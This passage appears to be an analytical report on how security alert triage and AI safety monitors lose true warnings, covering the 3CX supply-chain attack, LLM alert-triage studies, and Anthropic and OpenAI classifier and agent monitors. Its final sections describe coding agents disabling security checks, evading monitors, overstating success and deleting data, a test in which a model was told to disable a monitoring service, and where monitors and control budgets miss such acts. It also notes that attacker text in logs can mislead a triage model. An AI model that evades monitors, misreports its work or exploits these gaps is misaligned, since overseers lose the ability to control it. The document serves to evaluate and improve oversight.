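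Grouping can also remove information that responders need, even when the alert is kept. At the Illinois centre, the monitoring tool combined a scan of 200 computers into one alert and left out the list of computers. As a result, Yang and colleagues could identify the target in only 52% of alerts. They recovered many of the missing addresses from the network's connection logs, which raised the number of known targets from about 18,000 to 69,000. The centre deletes those logs after two years to save space, so later investigators could not do the same.

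### A pipeline from 11.8 trillion events to 81,573 alerts

Sophos' *A needle in a stack of needles* gives counts for each stage of a commercial system that monitors many organisations. The system took in 11.8 trillion events during the two weeks covered.

| Stage | Alerts left | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rules and models | 2.6 billion | 0.02% of events |
| Deduplication and correlation | 251.4 million | about 10% |
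| Exceptions for known harmless activity | 211 million | 84% |
| Selection of high and critical severity | 138,917 | 0.07% |
| Closure by a machine-learning model | 81,573 | 59% |

Written exceptions removed a much smaller share of alerts than any other stage. After detection, filtering by severity removed by far the largest share, and only about one alert in 1,500 passed. The detector usually assigns severity in advance, and Sophos acknowledges that these ratings are not always precise. The system keeps the less severe alerts, and analysts can consult them when investigating a more serious one.

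This arrangement worked in the example Sophos describes, where two alerts about possible password theft got through every stage. An analyst then looked at less severe alerts from the same user and computer and found two malware detections, which the model had scored as unlikely to be real threats. Together, the alerts revealed a program stealing information. The malware detections would probably have gone unread if the password alerts had not got through.

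The last stage relies on a model that Sophos trained on analysts' past decisions. One of its inputs is how often analysts investigated similar alerts before. This is a sensible guide to what is routine, but if analysts have wrongly dismissed a certain kind of alert, the model learns to do the same. Sophos tracks how many real threats the model closes and accepts a small number, because an attack typically sets off several alerts. But some attacks, like the cryptocurrency mining in Illinois, set off only one, at least in a single tool.

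Vendors have good reason to automate this work. *Carbon Filter* (Inam, Oliver and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single customer of an endpoint security product, which monitors laptops and servers, can face tens of millions of alerts a day. The system it describes compares the commands that started the programs behind the alerts, on the theory that most false alerts come from the same few routine commands. It identified 82% of false alerts. But it ranked a true alert as more suspicious than a false one only about 94% of the time, so some real attacks evidently resemble routine work. Other companies now use language models for this kind of triage.

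### The 3CX alerts of March 2023

In early 2023, attackers inserted malicious code into the desktop application of 3CX, a business telephone company that said more than 600,000 companies used its products. Customers received the code in seemingly normal updates from a supplier they trusted. Security specialists call this a supply-chain attack.

NCSC Ireland's *3CX Supply Chain Compromise*, a government advisory, dates the first detections by endpoint security products to 22 March. Customers began reporting on 3CX's forum that a SentinelOne security product was flagging the application and, in some cases, uninstalling it. According to TechTarget, forum moderators appeared to treat this as SentinelOne's error and told customers to contact that company.

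3CX's chief executive, Nick Galea, later said that staff had checked the application with VirusTotal, a website that scans a file with scores of antivirus programs. The scan found nothing, so they judged the SentinelOne alert to be a false positive. They repeated the scan a few days later with the same result. Galea said the alert was "not unusual for VoIP apps", which make telephone calls over the internet (quoted in Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive*, 2023).

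Meanwhile, many customers reached the same conclusion. ReversingLabs, a software security company, reports that many organisations, and many firms that manage security for others, set their systems to trust the application. Fortinet, another security company, says many of these exceptions were too broad.

On 29 March the security company CrowdStrike published a warning that the application was malicious, and SentinelOne and Sophos published their own reports the same day. 3CX began urging customers to uninstall the application. ReversingLabs examined it and found encrypted malicious code in altered copies of two standard software libraries. On 1 April, Galea confirmed that 3CX had been the victim of a supply-chain attack, which meant that a week of alerts had been correct.

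Accounts of what 3CX knew differ slightly. ITPro's *3CX CEO suggests state-sponsored hackers behind supply chain malware attack* quotes a forum post in which Galea dated the first report of the issue to the evening of 29 March. That fits CrowdStrike's warning, but Galea later said that 3CX had already investigated and dismissed the SentinelOne alert.

### Why the alerts looked false

The VirusTotal result was weaker evidence than it seemed. The endpoint products had reacted to what the application did on customers' computers, whereas a file scan mainly looks for code that antivirus companies already recognise. New malware can pass such a scan even if every antivirus engine works as intended, so 3CX could expect a clean result from either a harmless application or a new attack.

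Customers also had reason to trust 3CX's opinion of its own software, but 3CX could not vouch for software that attackers had altered inside its systems. The security firm Mandiant later traced the break-in to a trading program that a 3CX employee had downloaded in 2022. Zero Day's *Software Maker 3CX Was Compromised in First-of-its-Kind Threaded Supply-Chain Hack* reports that this program was also infected, so one supply-chain attack had led to another.

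The malware also waited seven days after installation before contacting the attackers' servers for its final stage, which delayed the more obvious evidence. Huntress, another security company, suggests this may explain why some users had not yet seen malicious activity. A customer who investigated on the first day could easily have found an odd alert but no sign of damage.

One of the alerts really was false. When Fortinet tested the installer, its product raised an alert because of how the application opens a network connection. The clean version sets off the same alert, so customers could safely make an exception for it. A week later, when the final stage tried to contact the attackers, the same product raised a different alert, which is very rarely false, and blocked the connection. An exception for only the first alert would have left the second in place, but an exception for the whole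 application could have hidden both. Elastic advised customers not to make exceptions for alerts about 3CX that involved injected code, whichever security product they used.

Several security companies' products had flagged the 3CX desktop app before CrowdStrike's warning. A forum post quoted in Help Net Security's *3CX customers targeted via trojanized desktop app* (2023) lists CrowdStrike, ESET, Palo Alto Networks and SentinelOne. Alerts from four products are much stronger evidence than an alert from one, but a customer who ran only one of them would have had to read the forum to learn about the others.

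3CX said that the attackers chose which victims would receive the later stages of the malware, and that the vast majority of computers with the malicious files never received them. The web page that the malware needed for its final stage stopped working early on 29 March, according to Fortinet, so a computer infected less than seven days earlier could no longer reach that stage. Many of the exceptions therefore probably caused no harm. The lost week mattered more for customers whose computers had installed the application earlier, because removing it in time would have prevented the final stage from arriving.

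3CX now has a forum section, *Security / Anti Virus Alerts*, where staff offer to pass customers' reports to the company whose product raised the alert. This gives someone the job of following up, but a report can still lapse. In an undated thread, *False positive EDR System Alert*, staff waited for a customer's details about an ESET alert, then eventually marked it as a false positive because they had received no update and no similar reports.

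## Language models that close security alerts

An exclusion tests one or two details of an event, such as whether an account name ends in a dollar sign. A language model can read the whole alert, along with the employee's job, usual hours and recent activity, and judge whether the flagged activity makes sense. In some designs it can close the alert without a human reading it.

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, measured how many attacks a language model loses when it closes security alerts. Canale built a simulated company and planted attacks in it to follow each one from its first log record to the analysts' queue.

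### From log records to alerts

The simulated company is based on Google's public descriptions of its systems. It has 200 employees with 343 devices, and 23 services running on 166 machines. Its 35 kinds of log record about 415,000 events a day. Canale wrote 26 types of attack, including an intruder using a stolen account from an unknown device and an insider using emergency access when there is no emergency. The simulation also contains harmless activity that resembles these attacks, such as engineers using emergency access during real incidents.

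Detectors read the events and produce signals, which are weak hints that something is unusual. A second stage, called fusion, gathers the signals about each person, device or service into a running risk score. A new signal of weight w changes the risk r to

1 − (1 − r)(1 − w)

so two signals of weight 0.5 bring the risk from 0 to 0.75. The risk halves every six hours. If it reaches 0.7, fusion raises an alert, provided that two signals support it or a single signal weighs at least 0.5.

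The more often a detection rule fires, the less weight its signals get. In the version Canale used to test the language model, a signal with score s from a rule that fires f times a day has weight s/(1 + f/10). A score of 0.8 gives a weight close to 0.8 if the rule hardly ever fires, but only 0.08 if it fires 90 times a day. This removes much of the noise, but it can also suppress a correct warning. One rule flags any program the company has never run. When Canale had the company install 300 new harmless programs a day, the rule fired so often that fusion's recall for attacks using new malicious programs fell from 70% to 5%.

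In the last stage, the language model receives the alert, up to 25 of the events behind it, and facts such as the person's role and whether they are on call. It labels the alert "malicious", "benign" or "needs review" and gives a confidence score between 0 and 1. A "benign" label with a confidence of at least 0.7 closes the alert. In the two-day test, about 422,500 events a day produced 4,732 signals and 85 alerts for the model to read.

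### Recall within an alert budget

Canale's simplest detectors, which match single events against 29 known bad patterns, found 73% of the attacks. They also raised 4,640 false positives a day, far more than a team could read.

Canale therefore measured recall within an alert budget. The method ranks the alerts by score, goes down the list until the false positives use up the budget, and counts the attacks found by then. Ordinary recall also counts attacks further down the list, which nobody will get to. The simple patterns found 1% of the attacks with a budget of 100 false positives a day and none with a budget of ten. Fusion found 49% with a budget of ten.

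The measure is somewhat generous because it uses knowledge of which alerts are false to set the cut-off. Canale also set the thresholds on three simulated periods and applied them to seven others. The best versions of fusion kept nearly all their recall, but each exceeded ten false positives a day in two to four of the seven periods. Growth reduced performance more. With ten times as many people and ten times as much traffic, the recall of one of the better systems within the same budget fell from 62% to 32%, because there was ten times as much harmless activity for each attack.

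### What the model closed

Canale's main test of the language model covered a day and a half containing 73 attacks. Fusion raised at least one alert for 39 of them. Of its 114 alerts, 59 gave the model at least one event from an attack. Canale tried two Google models, the small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and the more capable Gemini 4.

| Triage | Recall | False positives a day | Attack alerts closed | Detected attacks left with no alert |
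|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 32.7 | None | None |
| Flash-Lite | 30% | 2.7 | 31 of 59 | 17 of 39 |
| Flash-Lite, with limits on closing | 38% | 7.3 | 17 of 59 | 11 of 39 |
| Gemini 4 | 37% | 3.3 | 21 of 59 | 12 of 39 |
| Gemini 4, severe signals bypass the model | 41% | 2.0 | 22 of 59 | 9 of 39 |
| Gemini 4, searching the logs itself | 41% | 9.3 | 18 of 46 | 9 of 39 |

Gemini 4 and Flash-Lite each removed about 90% of the false positives when they read every alert, and precision rose from 57% to 88%. However, between 31% and 44% of the attacks that fusion had detected no longer had any alert, a loss that a team watching only false positives and precision would miss. Gemini 4 kept alerts for 27 of the 39 attacks, a recall of 69%. Multiplying this by fusion's recall of 53% gives the 37% in the table.

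The two models often had the right records but classified them as harmless. On real attacks, more than half of the events they cited belonged to the attack. Neither model cited an event that was missing from the alert, so invented evidence does not explain the lost warnings. Context helped Flash-Lite, whose recall fell from 30% to 21% when Canale withheld the facts about people's roles and hours.

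On the same simulated days, a team with no language model could have read fusion's alerts in order of risk until it reached ten false positives a day. It would have found 41% of the attacks, slightly more than the 37% that remained after Gemini 4's triage, although Gemini 4 produced a cleaner queue.

Speed is a better argument for automation, because an alert that analysts reach too late is also lost. Canale simulated a policy in which the model's verdicts could close alerts or cut off a suspicious account or machine at once. The policy contained 17 attacks, in a median of 8.9 minutes, and left analysts six reviews a day. Analysts who reviewed every alert contained 32 attacks, but took a median of 28.7 minutes and had 76 reviews a day. About two of the policy's 16 automatic actions each day affected harmless activity.

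### Why an attack can outlast a closed alert

Suppose an intruder takes over an employee's account and uses it to make a company service copy a database. Fusion may raise one alert about the employee and another about the service. If the model closes the first because the employee often works late, an analyst can still open the second and trace the attack back. The attack disappears from the queue only if the model closes every alert about it.

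The number of closed alerts is therefore a poor measure of how many attacks are lost. When severe signals bypassed Gemini 4, it closed one more attack alert than before but lost three fewer attacks. If it closed each attack alert independently with a probability of 36% (21 of 59), it would close both alerts of a two-alert attack only 13% of the time. The real figure is probably higher, because alerts about the same attack share evidence and the model may misread both for the same reason.

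A version that Canale calls graph fusion strengthens this protection. It links people, devices and services that appear in the same events, and passes 40% of a signal's weight to anything directly linked. With a limit of ten false positives a day, these links raised recall from 62% to 81% for attacks that left traces in more than one layer of the company's systems. They also made more work for analysts, because a detected attack led to alerts on an average of 4.3 people, devices or services, compared with 2.2 without the links.

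### A policy that decides before the model

Canale's complete system uses graph fusion and rules tuned to the company's normal activity. Rare and severe signals, such as a program breaking out of the container meant to isolate it, go straight to analysts. A fixed policy then routes the remaining alerts by risk score. Alerts with a score of 0.9 or more bypass the model and go to an analyst. The model may close the others, but only if it classifies them as benign with a confidence of at least 0.9.

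Over three simulated two-day periods, the detection stages found 127 of 209 attacks (61%), with 17.8 false positives a day. Of those 127 attacks, 102 would reach an analyst whatever the language model answered, and the other 25 depended on its answer. Gemini 4 cut the false positives to 5.8 a day without losing any of those 25 attacks. It closed 109 of the 395 attack alerts it read, but at least one other alert stayed open for each attack.

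Canale then generated three new periods without changing the system. The system kept 57% of the attacks, again at 5.8 false positives a day, but this time Gemini 4 erased four of the 23 that depended on it. Over all six periods, it erased four of 48, or about 8%. At that rate, a model would have about a one-in-nine chance of erasing none of 25 attacks, so the perfect result in the first three periods was weak evidence that the design was safe. Canale also notes that Gemini 4 can give different answers to the same alert.

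A much larger loss occurred before alerts reached the model. Canale wrote ten of the 26 attack types after tuning the rules. In the first three periods, the system detected 14 of 81 attacks of these newer types (17%), compared with 113 of 128 attacks of the older types (88%). Gemini 4 did not change either figure. Tuning included adding exceptions to the rules, so some of these losses may also be suppression.

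Canale attributes the system's results to the policy, but in the study's own comparisons the earlier stages contributed more. In one simulated period, Gemini 4 kept 37% of the attacks when it read alerts from ordinary fusion and 67% with alerts from graph fusion with tuned rules, both at 3.3 false positives a day. The limits on closing alerts prevented the loss of four of the 209 attacks and added 2.5 false positives a day. Checking the risk before calling the model, rather than afterwards, reduced calls by 19% without changing any decisions.

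The policy of sending high-risk alerts to an analyst matters more when the model is bad. One small model, used in place of Gemini 4, closed the alerts for 15 of the 25 attacks left to it, but the policy kept it from closing alerts for the other 102. Text that an attacker writes into a log can also mislead a model that reads it, even if the model's instructions say to treat log contents as untrusted, but a high-risk alert still reaches an analyst.

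The simulation makes all these systems look better than they would in practice in some respects. Every log is present, and the two-day periods contain about 49 attacks a day in a company of 200 people. With a realistic number of attacks, false positives would make up much more of the queue. Canale also ran the detection stages on real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which include staged intrusions. Even when allowed 100 false positives a day, the stages raised only one alert that found the intruders.

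### Training a small model to triage

A company that cannot send its logs to an outside provider might train a small model of its own. Canale trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, on alerts from ten other simulated periods. The training data left out the ten newer attack types, four of which produce alerts that reach triage. Canale first used supervised training, in which the model learns from correct answers, and then added reinforcement learning, in which it tries various answers and receives a score for each.

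| Training | Familiar attack alerts closed | Unseen attack alerts closed | False positives closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, one pass through the data | 11% | 36% | 89% |
| Supervised, two passes | 2% | 13% | 89% |
| One supervised pass, then reinforcement learning (six runs) | 14% to 34% | 43% to 86% | 94% to 99% |

Reinforcement learning made the model more likely to close alerts of every kind, and its handling of unseen types of attack worsened most. The scoring may explain why. Closing an alert earned 1 point if it was harmless and lost 1 point if it was an attack. Sending it for review earned nothing if it was harmless and half a point if it was an attack. If the probability of an attack is p, closing scores 1 − 2p on average and review scores 0.5p, so closing scores higher whenever p is below 40%.

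Few security teams would accept a 39% chance of closing an attack. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, derive the threshold from the cost of each mistake: a team should escalate an alert when the probability of an attack is at least

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed attack)

If a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for escalating an alert is 1/11, or about 9%. The formula requires calibrated scores, meaning that about 9% of alerts scored 0.09 are attacks. In a simulation with public network data, Chowdhury and Tanvir found that a rule that escalated only alerts with raw scores of 0.7 or more missed considerably more attacks.

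Canale tested the scoring explanation by raising the penalty for closing an attack alert from 1 point to 5, which moves the break-even probability to about 15%. In one run, the share of unseen attack alerts that the model closed fell from 57% to 43%, but in another it rose from 68% to 70%. The training method rescales scores within each small group of answers, so a larger penalty often has no effect, and the explanation remains unproven.

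The finding also has a narrow basis, since 56 of the 83 unseen attack alerts concerned emergency access without an incident. When the training data included every attack type, reinforcement learning cut the share of attack alerts that the model wrongly closed from 27% to 16% in a single run. A team that tested only on familiar attacks could easily have concluded that the method was safe.

The trained models also stated a confidence of 0.9 for every answer, because every example in their supervised training did. The rule that a model needed a confidence of 0.9 to close an alert therefore never prevented a closure. Only the risk limit and the direct route for severe signals protected alerts about attacks from being closed.

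### Studies that report fewer misses

Several other studies report large cuts in workload or better decisions. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes a system in daily use at Sophos. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) divides triage among several cooperating language-model agents. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) compares five common agent designs with its own, AIDA. These studies and Canale's use different definitions of a miss and different sources for the correct answers.

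| Study | Data | Source of the right answers | What counts as a miss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turcotte and colleagues | About 3.1 million live alerts over six months | Analysts' decisions | A closed alert that an analyst would have investigated | 61% fewer alerts, 1.36% missed |
| Wei and colleagues | Records of real investigations | Analysts' recorded outcomes | Unclear | "False positive rate" down from 24.9% to 14.2% |
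| Tsegai and colleagues | 1,247 replayed alerts | Records of a staged attack | A closed alert that belongs to the attack | AIDA closed 82% of alerts and missed 3.1% |
| Canale | Six simulated two-day periods | The simulator | A detected attack with no alert left | 5.8 false positives a day, 4 of 255 detected attacks lost |

Counting missed alerts instead of missed attacks can reverse a result. All 225 attack alerts in the main test by Tsegai and colleagues came from one campaign, and even the weakest design escalated 67 of them. If the researchers had counted the campaign as a single attack, as Canale does, no design would have missed it. In the first three periods of Canale's complete system, Gemini 4 lost no attacks, but it would have missed 28% if Canale had counted alerts.

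**AACT** learns from analysts' past decisions, like the Sophos model described earlier, and is not a language model. It closes alerts that an analyst would probably not investigate, but still sends analysts a sample of them from every category. Turcotte and colleagues used this sample to estimate the 1.36%, which gave them direct evidence about closed alerts that most operators lack. In all but two cases, the security event behind a wrongly closed alert had also produced another alert that the system kept.

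The sample cannot reveal every miss, because the analyst who checks it may repeat the mistake that the system learned. The system missed two events completely, and both misses followed from alerts that analysts had mislabelled. The alerts were also far from raw, because Sophos had already removed duplicates and applied its rules. Analysts investigated 13% of the 1.2 million alerts in the researchers' dataset, a much larger share than real attacks caused at the Illinois centre.

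Wei and colleagues say they computed CORTEX's 14.2% "false positive rate" as a share of predictions that an alert needed no action, not of harmless alerts as is usual. Taken literally, this would mean that about one in seven dismissed alerts did need action. Their results table omits recall but gives an F1 score of 0.78 for alerts that needed action. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so recall could be anywhere from 64% to 100%. The system escalates an alert if any of its checks recommends it, which should favour recall, but the published figures are not enough to confirm this.

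**AIDA.** Tsegai and colleagues replayed four days of logs from a simulated company network and gave each agent one alert at a time, along with tools to search the surrounding records. All the agents in the main comparison ran on GPT-4.1, an April 2025 model that is well behind those of late 2026. The five common designs closed between 40% and 70% of the attack alerts.

The language models often treated an empty search as evidence that nothing was wrong, much as 3CX's staff treated a clean file scan. One design closed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned nothing, but 30.3% when at least one search returned records. Asking an agent to review its own decision introduced more mistakes than it corrected. In one design the review corrected 16 mistakes and introduced 79, and in another it corrected 25 and introduced 132.

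In AIDA, one agent gathers evidence and commits to a verdict, a second challenges it without seeing the first one's reasoning, and a third decides. AIDA can close an alert only if it has positive evidence that the activity was harmless or its search was complete enough. It averaged 4.8 searches before closing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one.

The first agent's way of gathering evidence and its stricter instructions about empty searches are more likely than the debate between agents to be why the system caught the attacks. On a subset of 300 alerts, the first agent alone had the same recall as the full system, 92.6%. In all 31 cases where the third agent overruled the first, it closed a harmless alert that the first would have escalated.

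The 3.1% average also mostly reflects AIDA's performance on web scanning, which accounted for 220 of the 225 attack alerts. AIDA caught 217 of those, but missed all three alerts about scans for network services and one of the two about an intruder gaining administrator rights. Five alerts are too few for a firm conclusion, but an alert about administrator rights matters much more to a defender than one of a hundred alerts about web scanning. In a second scenario with a wider range of attacks, AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts.

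Access to the surrounding logs seems to make a large difference. *CT0* (2026) tested a security model on 1.6 million alerts from the same family of simulated networks, but gave it only the type of each alert and a rough count. The researchers grouped the alerts and let the model choose about a quarter of the groups for review. It kept 6% of the groups that contained attacks, while a random choice would have kept about 25%. Ranking the groups by their number of alerts kept 42%, probably because scanning sets off so many alerts.

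Some favourable results rest on very little data. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that a language-model agent had 100% recall, compared with 75% for fixed rules. The test used six invented alerts, and the difference came from just one.

Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 studies of alert screening and found that few had tested their methods in a working security operations centre. They recommend that studies of filters report how much work a filter saves at a fixed miss rate and test the filter on alerts from a later period than the training data. The figures for AACT show why the miss rate must be held constant. On Sophos' own alerts, a setting that missed 1.5% of the alerts worth investigating removed 34% of the queue. On a public dataset from simulated networks, Turcotte and colleagues used a setting that removed 95% of the alerts but missed 9% of the malicious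 ones.

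## Two-stage monitors for AI models and coding agents

AI companies now place similar chains of monitors around their own models. A check that takes little compute screens every conversation with a low threshold for flagging, and a slower, more accurate model reviews the flagged ones. The slower model clears nearly all of them, usually correctly, but when it clears a harmful conversation, it discards a correct warning from the first check.

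### Anthropic's probe and classifier

Anthropic uses such a chain to keep its Claude models from helping people build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the version designed for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The check that uses less computation is a linear probe. While Claude writes a reply, it computes many internal values, called activations, for each token (a word or part of a word). The probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results to score how likely the exchange is to be harmful. Claude already computes these activations to write the reply, so the probe adds very little computation. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, the researchers estimated that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4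 billion parameters.

The probe uses a running average over recent tokens because a single odd token can score high by accident. An average can hide a brief warning, as with the agent that copied a password file in one of its 200 steps. But the probe's average covers only a short stretch of text, and a high value at any point escalates the exchange.

Escalated exchanges go to a classifier that Anthropic trained from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It reads the user's request and Claude's reply together, and the system combines the two scores:

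final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The scores are logits, which are logarithms of the odds that the exchange is harmful. Suppose the probe's score is 2 (an 88% probability of harm) and the classifier's is −4 (2%). The final score is −0.7, a probability of 33%. The classifier greatly lowered the final score, but a higher score from the probe could have outweighed it. In tests, the combination let through fewer harmful replies than either part alone, probably because the two tended to make different mistakes.

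The researchers compared this system with three earlier ones:

| System, newest first | Traffic sent to the stronger classifier | Traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, then classifier | 5.5% | 0.050% | 3.5 |
| Small model, then classifier | About 10% | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| One classifier for all traffic | 100% | 0.038% | 150 |
| Separate classifiers for requests and replies | Not applicable | 0.073% | 100 |

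The newest system uses about one fortieth as much computing as running one classifier on everything. Some of that saving came from newer models and more efficient software, which cut the stronger classifier's computing to a third even without a screen in front of it. The probe accounts for most of the rest. In the previous system, a small model read all the traffic and used 77% of the computing. Eliminating that computing and sending about half as much traffic to the classifier are enough to explain the fall from 27.8 to 3.5. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4.

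### Working out recall from the published rates

The rates for the newest system come from a month-long shadow deployment that began in December 2025, in which the system scored real traffic without acting on the results. Anthropic describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries that the system would have refused. It therefore includes any harmful queries the system caught, so at most 0.05% of traffic would have been wrongly refused.

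Out of a million exchanges, the probe escalates about 55,000 and the system refuses 500. It clears the other 54,500, or 99% of those flagged. These numbers put an upper limit on false positives but give little information about recall. Two invented cases illustrate this, both assuming that 100 of the million exchanges are harmful.

| Per million exchanges | Accurate second stage | Poor second stage |
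|---|---|---|
| Escalated by the probe | 55,000 | 55,000 |
| Harmful exchanges among them | 98 | 98 |
| Harmful exchanges refused | 95 | 30 |
| Harmless exchanges refused | 405 | 470 |
| Total refused | 500 | 500 |
| End-to-end recall | 95% | 30% |

Anthropic would have observed the same escalation and refusal rates in either case. The rates would limit recall only if harmful exchanges were more common than refusals. For example, if 1,000 exchanges in a million were harmful, a system that refused 500 could catch at most half of them.

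Tests on known harmful requests provide better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues ran an earlier version of the probe by itself on about 7,000 exchanges in which testers tried to get weapons information. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, about 1.4% of the attempts succeeded. This implies a recall of at most 98.6%, and less if some of the attempts never drew a harmful reply from Claude. In production the probe only has to escalate an exchange, so its threshold can be lower and its recall higher. But the classifier can then clear some of the harmful exchanges that the probe escalated.

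Testers also made about 198,000 attempts to get past the complete system and found one serious weakness, which is good evidence that the system is hard to beat. This result doesn't measure the classifiers' recall, because an attempt can fail when Claude refuses to answer, even if the classifiers miss it.

### OpenAI's two tiers

OpenAI also uses two stages, but the first checks for topic rather than harm. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's public account of the model's testing and safeguards, describes several fast classifiers that check whether a conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If any of them flags the conversation, a second model trained to reason about safety compares the reply with a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high.

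The topic check should therefore flag a virology student's homework question, and the second model should clear it. Most conversations that the second model clears were flagged only for their topic, and the system loses a warning only when that model clears a dangerous reply. For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI also has classifiers that read the model's activations and pause its reply while a separate check decides whether it is harmful, so the text does not get through during the check.

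OpenAI tests both tiers together, so it does not have to multiply separate recall figures. But the test cases are deliberately difficult. They include borderline conversations from real traffic, cases that OpenAI's investigators want the system to catch, and artificial examples of behaviour that has not appeared in production. Recall on these cases can differ considerably from recall in live use.

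SecureBio, an outside organisation, tested a version of GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on. The system refused 82.9% of the biology requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. SecureBio counted evasive replies as refusals, so the figures combine the effects of the model's own caution and the monitors. They do not show which part failed on the remaining 17%.

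Separate figures for the model and its monitor are just as hard to combine. *ChatGPT agent evals and safeguards*, an outside summary of OpenAI's precautions for a 2025 product, gives catch rates of 88% and 97% for the model's training on two sets of dangerous requests, and 84% for the monitor on another set. If the model and the monitor make the same mistakes, as Yang's two judges often did, the share of dangerous requests that get past both is higher than the roughly 2% obtained by multiplying the miss rates of 12% and 16%. OpenAI says it trains the newer model's refusals separately from its classifiers to make such shared mistakes less likely.

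### Monitoring OpenAI's own coding agents

Misuse monitors look for dangerous requests from users. In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitor that instead looks for harmful actions by the coding agents its employees use. For example, an agent asked to fix a bug might disable a security check that was in its way or upload private code to a public website.

The monitor covered 99.9% of this traffic, and most of the rest came from custom or local setups. After the agent had acted, a language model, at that time GPT-5.4 Thinking, read each session, including the employee's instructions, the agent's actions and the agent's chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works). The model then rated the severity of any misbehaviour, and the more serious cases went to people for review within 30 minutes.

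SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that the monitor read tens of millions of sessions in the first five months, and about 1,000 of them led to moderate-severity alerts. Many of these alerts came from staff deliberately testing the system. No real session received the highest severity rating, and the monitor flagged every case that employees reported separately.

A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, which a team can easily read. Warnings are therefore unlikely to be lost because the queue is overloaded, but a warning can be lost if its severity rating is too low for it to enter the queue. Proposed AI control schemes are meant to keep a model safe even if it works against its operators, and they have a similar weakness. They review only the most suspicious outputs, up to the limit of a fixed budget, so a true alert below the cutoff goes unread.

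In September 2026, OpenAI described its severity scale, which runs from 0 to 4. Overstating success is typically low severity. Level 3 is for actions a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without permission. Level 4 is for actions that seem to be part of a broader misaligned plan.

OpenAI used this scale to predict how GPT-6 Astra would behave as an internal coding agent. It took 54,218 past tasks, had the model produce the next part of each one with simulated tools, and ran the monitor on the results. The monitor rated 34 tasks at level 3 and none at level 4, but it put nearly 7,400 at level 1 or 2. If one in 200 of those lower ratings should have been a 3, the true number of serious cases would be more than double the 34 it found. A low rating can suppress an alert even when the monitor has detected and recorded the behaviour.

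The choice of scale also makes the results hard to compare with other measurements. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real sessions and found severe cases of agents evading monitors in about 2% of them and of agents misrepresenting their success in about another 2%. OpenAI's moderate alerts amounted to at most one session in 10,000. The agents and users were different, and "severe" probably had a different meaning too. OpenAI's monitor could easily have given a low rating to a false claim of success that the outside researchers counted as severe.

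### What no alerts at the highest level can mean

The absence of top-level alerts has at least three possible explanations. The agents may never have pursued a broader harmful plan. They may have pursued one in sessions where the monitor flagged nothing. Or the monitor may have flagged part of the plan but rated it as an ordinary mistake. Because the same monitor finds the behaviour and rates it, its alert count can't be used to tell which explanation is correct.

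The zero is more reassuring if the monitor has high recall for such plans. If ten sessions had involved one, a monitor that gives half of such sessions the highest rating would have had only about a 0.1% chance of missing all ten. A monitor that gives one in ten the highest rating would have had a 35% chance. The zero is therefore strong evidence against frequent, obvious plans, but much weaker evidence against a few subtle ones.

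OpenAI has tested the monitor with artificial cases, and some received the highest rating, so the monitor can give it. By September, the only other sessions with that rating were ones OpenAI considered false positives. The claim that there had been no real cases by then also depended on the judgment that those alerts were false.

Another test suggests that a monitoring system can rate misbehaviour too low even when the behaviour is visible. OpenAI told Astra to carry out a forbidden task, such as disabling a monitoring service, during ordinary coding work, then removed that instruction from the record that the monitors read. A monitor built for this test, with access to everything the agent had done, caught nearly every successful attempt. OpenAI's production system sometimes failed to give the attempt its highest priority, the only one that pages the security team. In a real emergency, a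 lower priority could delay the response by hours. Because Astra was told to misbehave, the test does not show how often it would do so unprompted.

Changes in the agent can also affect the number of flags. In the simulation, Astra received 34 flags at level 3 and the older GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. OpenAI takes this as evidence that Astra behaves better, but it also found that monitors can learn less from Astra's reasoning. If the two models misbehaved equally often, the monitor would have to catch less than half as large a share of Astra's misbehavior as of Sol's, for example 37% instead of 80%. That is a large drop, and Astra also did much better in tests that do not use the severity ratings, so a real improvement seems likely, though its size is less certain.

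### Agreement with employee reports

Employees are more likely to notice an agent's misbehaviour when the results are conspicuous. If an agent deletes someone's files, the owner will probably complain, and a monitor that reads the deletion command will probably flag it. But employees and the monitor may both miss an agent quietly weakening a test.

In a hypothetical set of 100 harmful sessions, 20 are conspicuous and 80 are subtle. The monitor flags all of the conspicuous sessions and eight of the subtle ones. Employees report ten of the conspicuous ones. The monitor flagged all ten reported sessions, but its recall across the full set is only 28%.

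The number of reports matters too. Even if employees reported a random sample of harmful sessions, and the monitor had flagged all ten that they reported, the result would be statistically consistent with a recall as low as 74%. With 100 such reports, the lower limit would be about 97%. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the monitor also found incidents that no employee had reported. This makes the monitor more useful, but it also shows that employee reports are an incomplete check on it.

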